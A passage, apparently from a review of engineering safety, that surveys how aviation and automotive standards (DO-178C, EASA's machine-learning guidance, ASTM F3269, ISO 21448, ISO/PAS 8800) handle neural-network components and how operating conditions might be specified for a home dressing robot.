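Established safety standards are poorly suited to learned components. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, has developers trace code back to requirements. An engineer can trace a line of code that closes a valve, but not one of the millions of weights in a neural network.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning puts more weight on data and testing. An applicant has to define the conditions in which the component will operate, show that the data represent those conditions, and provide evidence that the network performs well on new data and tolerates disturbances. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them and leaves more independent systems for later. For aircraft functions that are too complex to verify fully, the standard ASTM F3269 describes a runtime-assurance design,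 in which a monitor switches control to a simpler backup when the complex function leaves its permitted range.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but misreads a scene. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) deals specifically with AI. It calls for safety requirements for the AI component that are derived from those for the vehicle, requirements for the data, and an argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. This is close to what Seshia and colleagues recommend, but the derivation need not be formal. None of these documents requires a formal proof about the network.

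These requirements rely heavily on a description of the operating conditions. Leahy and colleagues recommend extending such descriptions from road vehicles to other settings, such as homes, where conditions vary in different ways. For the dressing robot, the description might require a seated user, good indoor lighting and a garment that contrasts with the user's clothes. A light sensor can check the lighting, but the robot would need its camera to check the contrast, and a carer might have to confirm it before the session starts.
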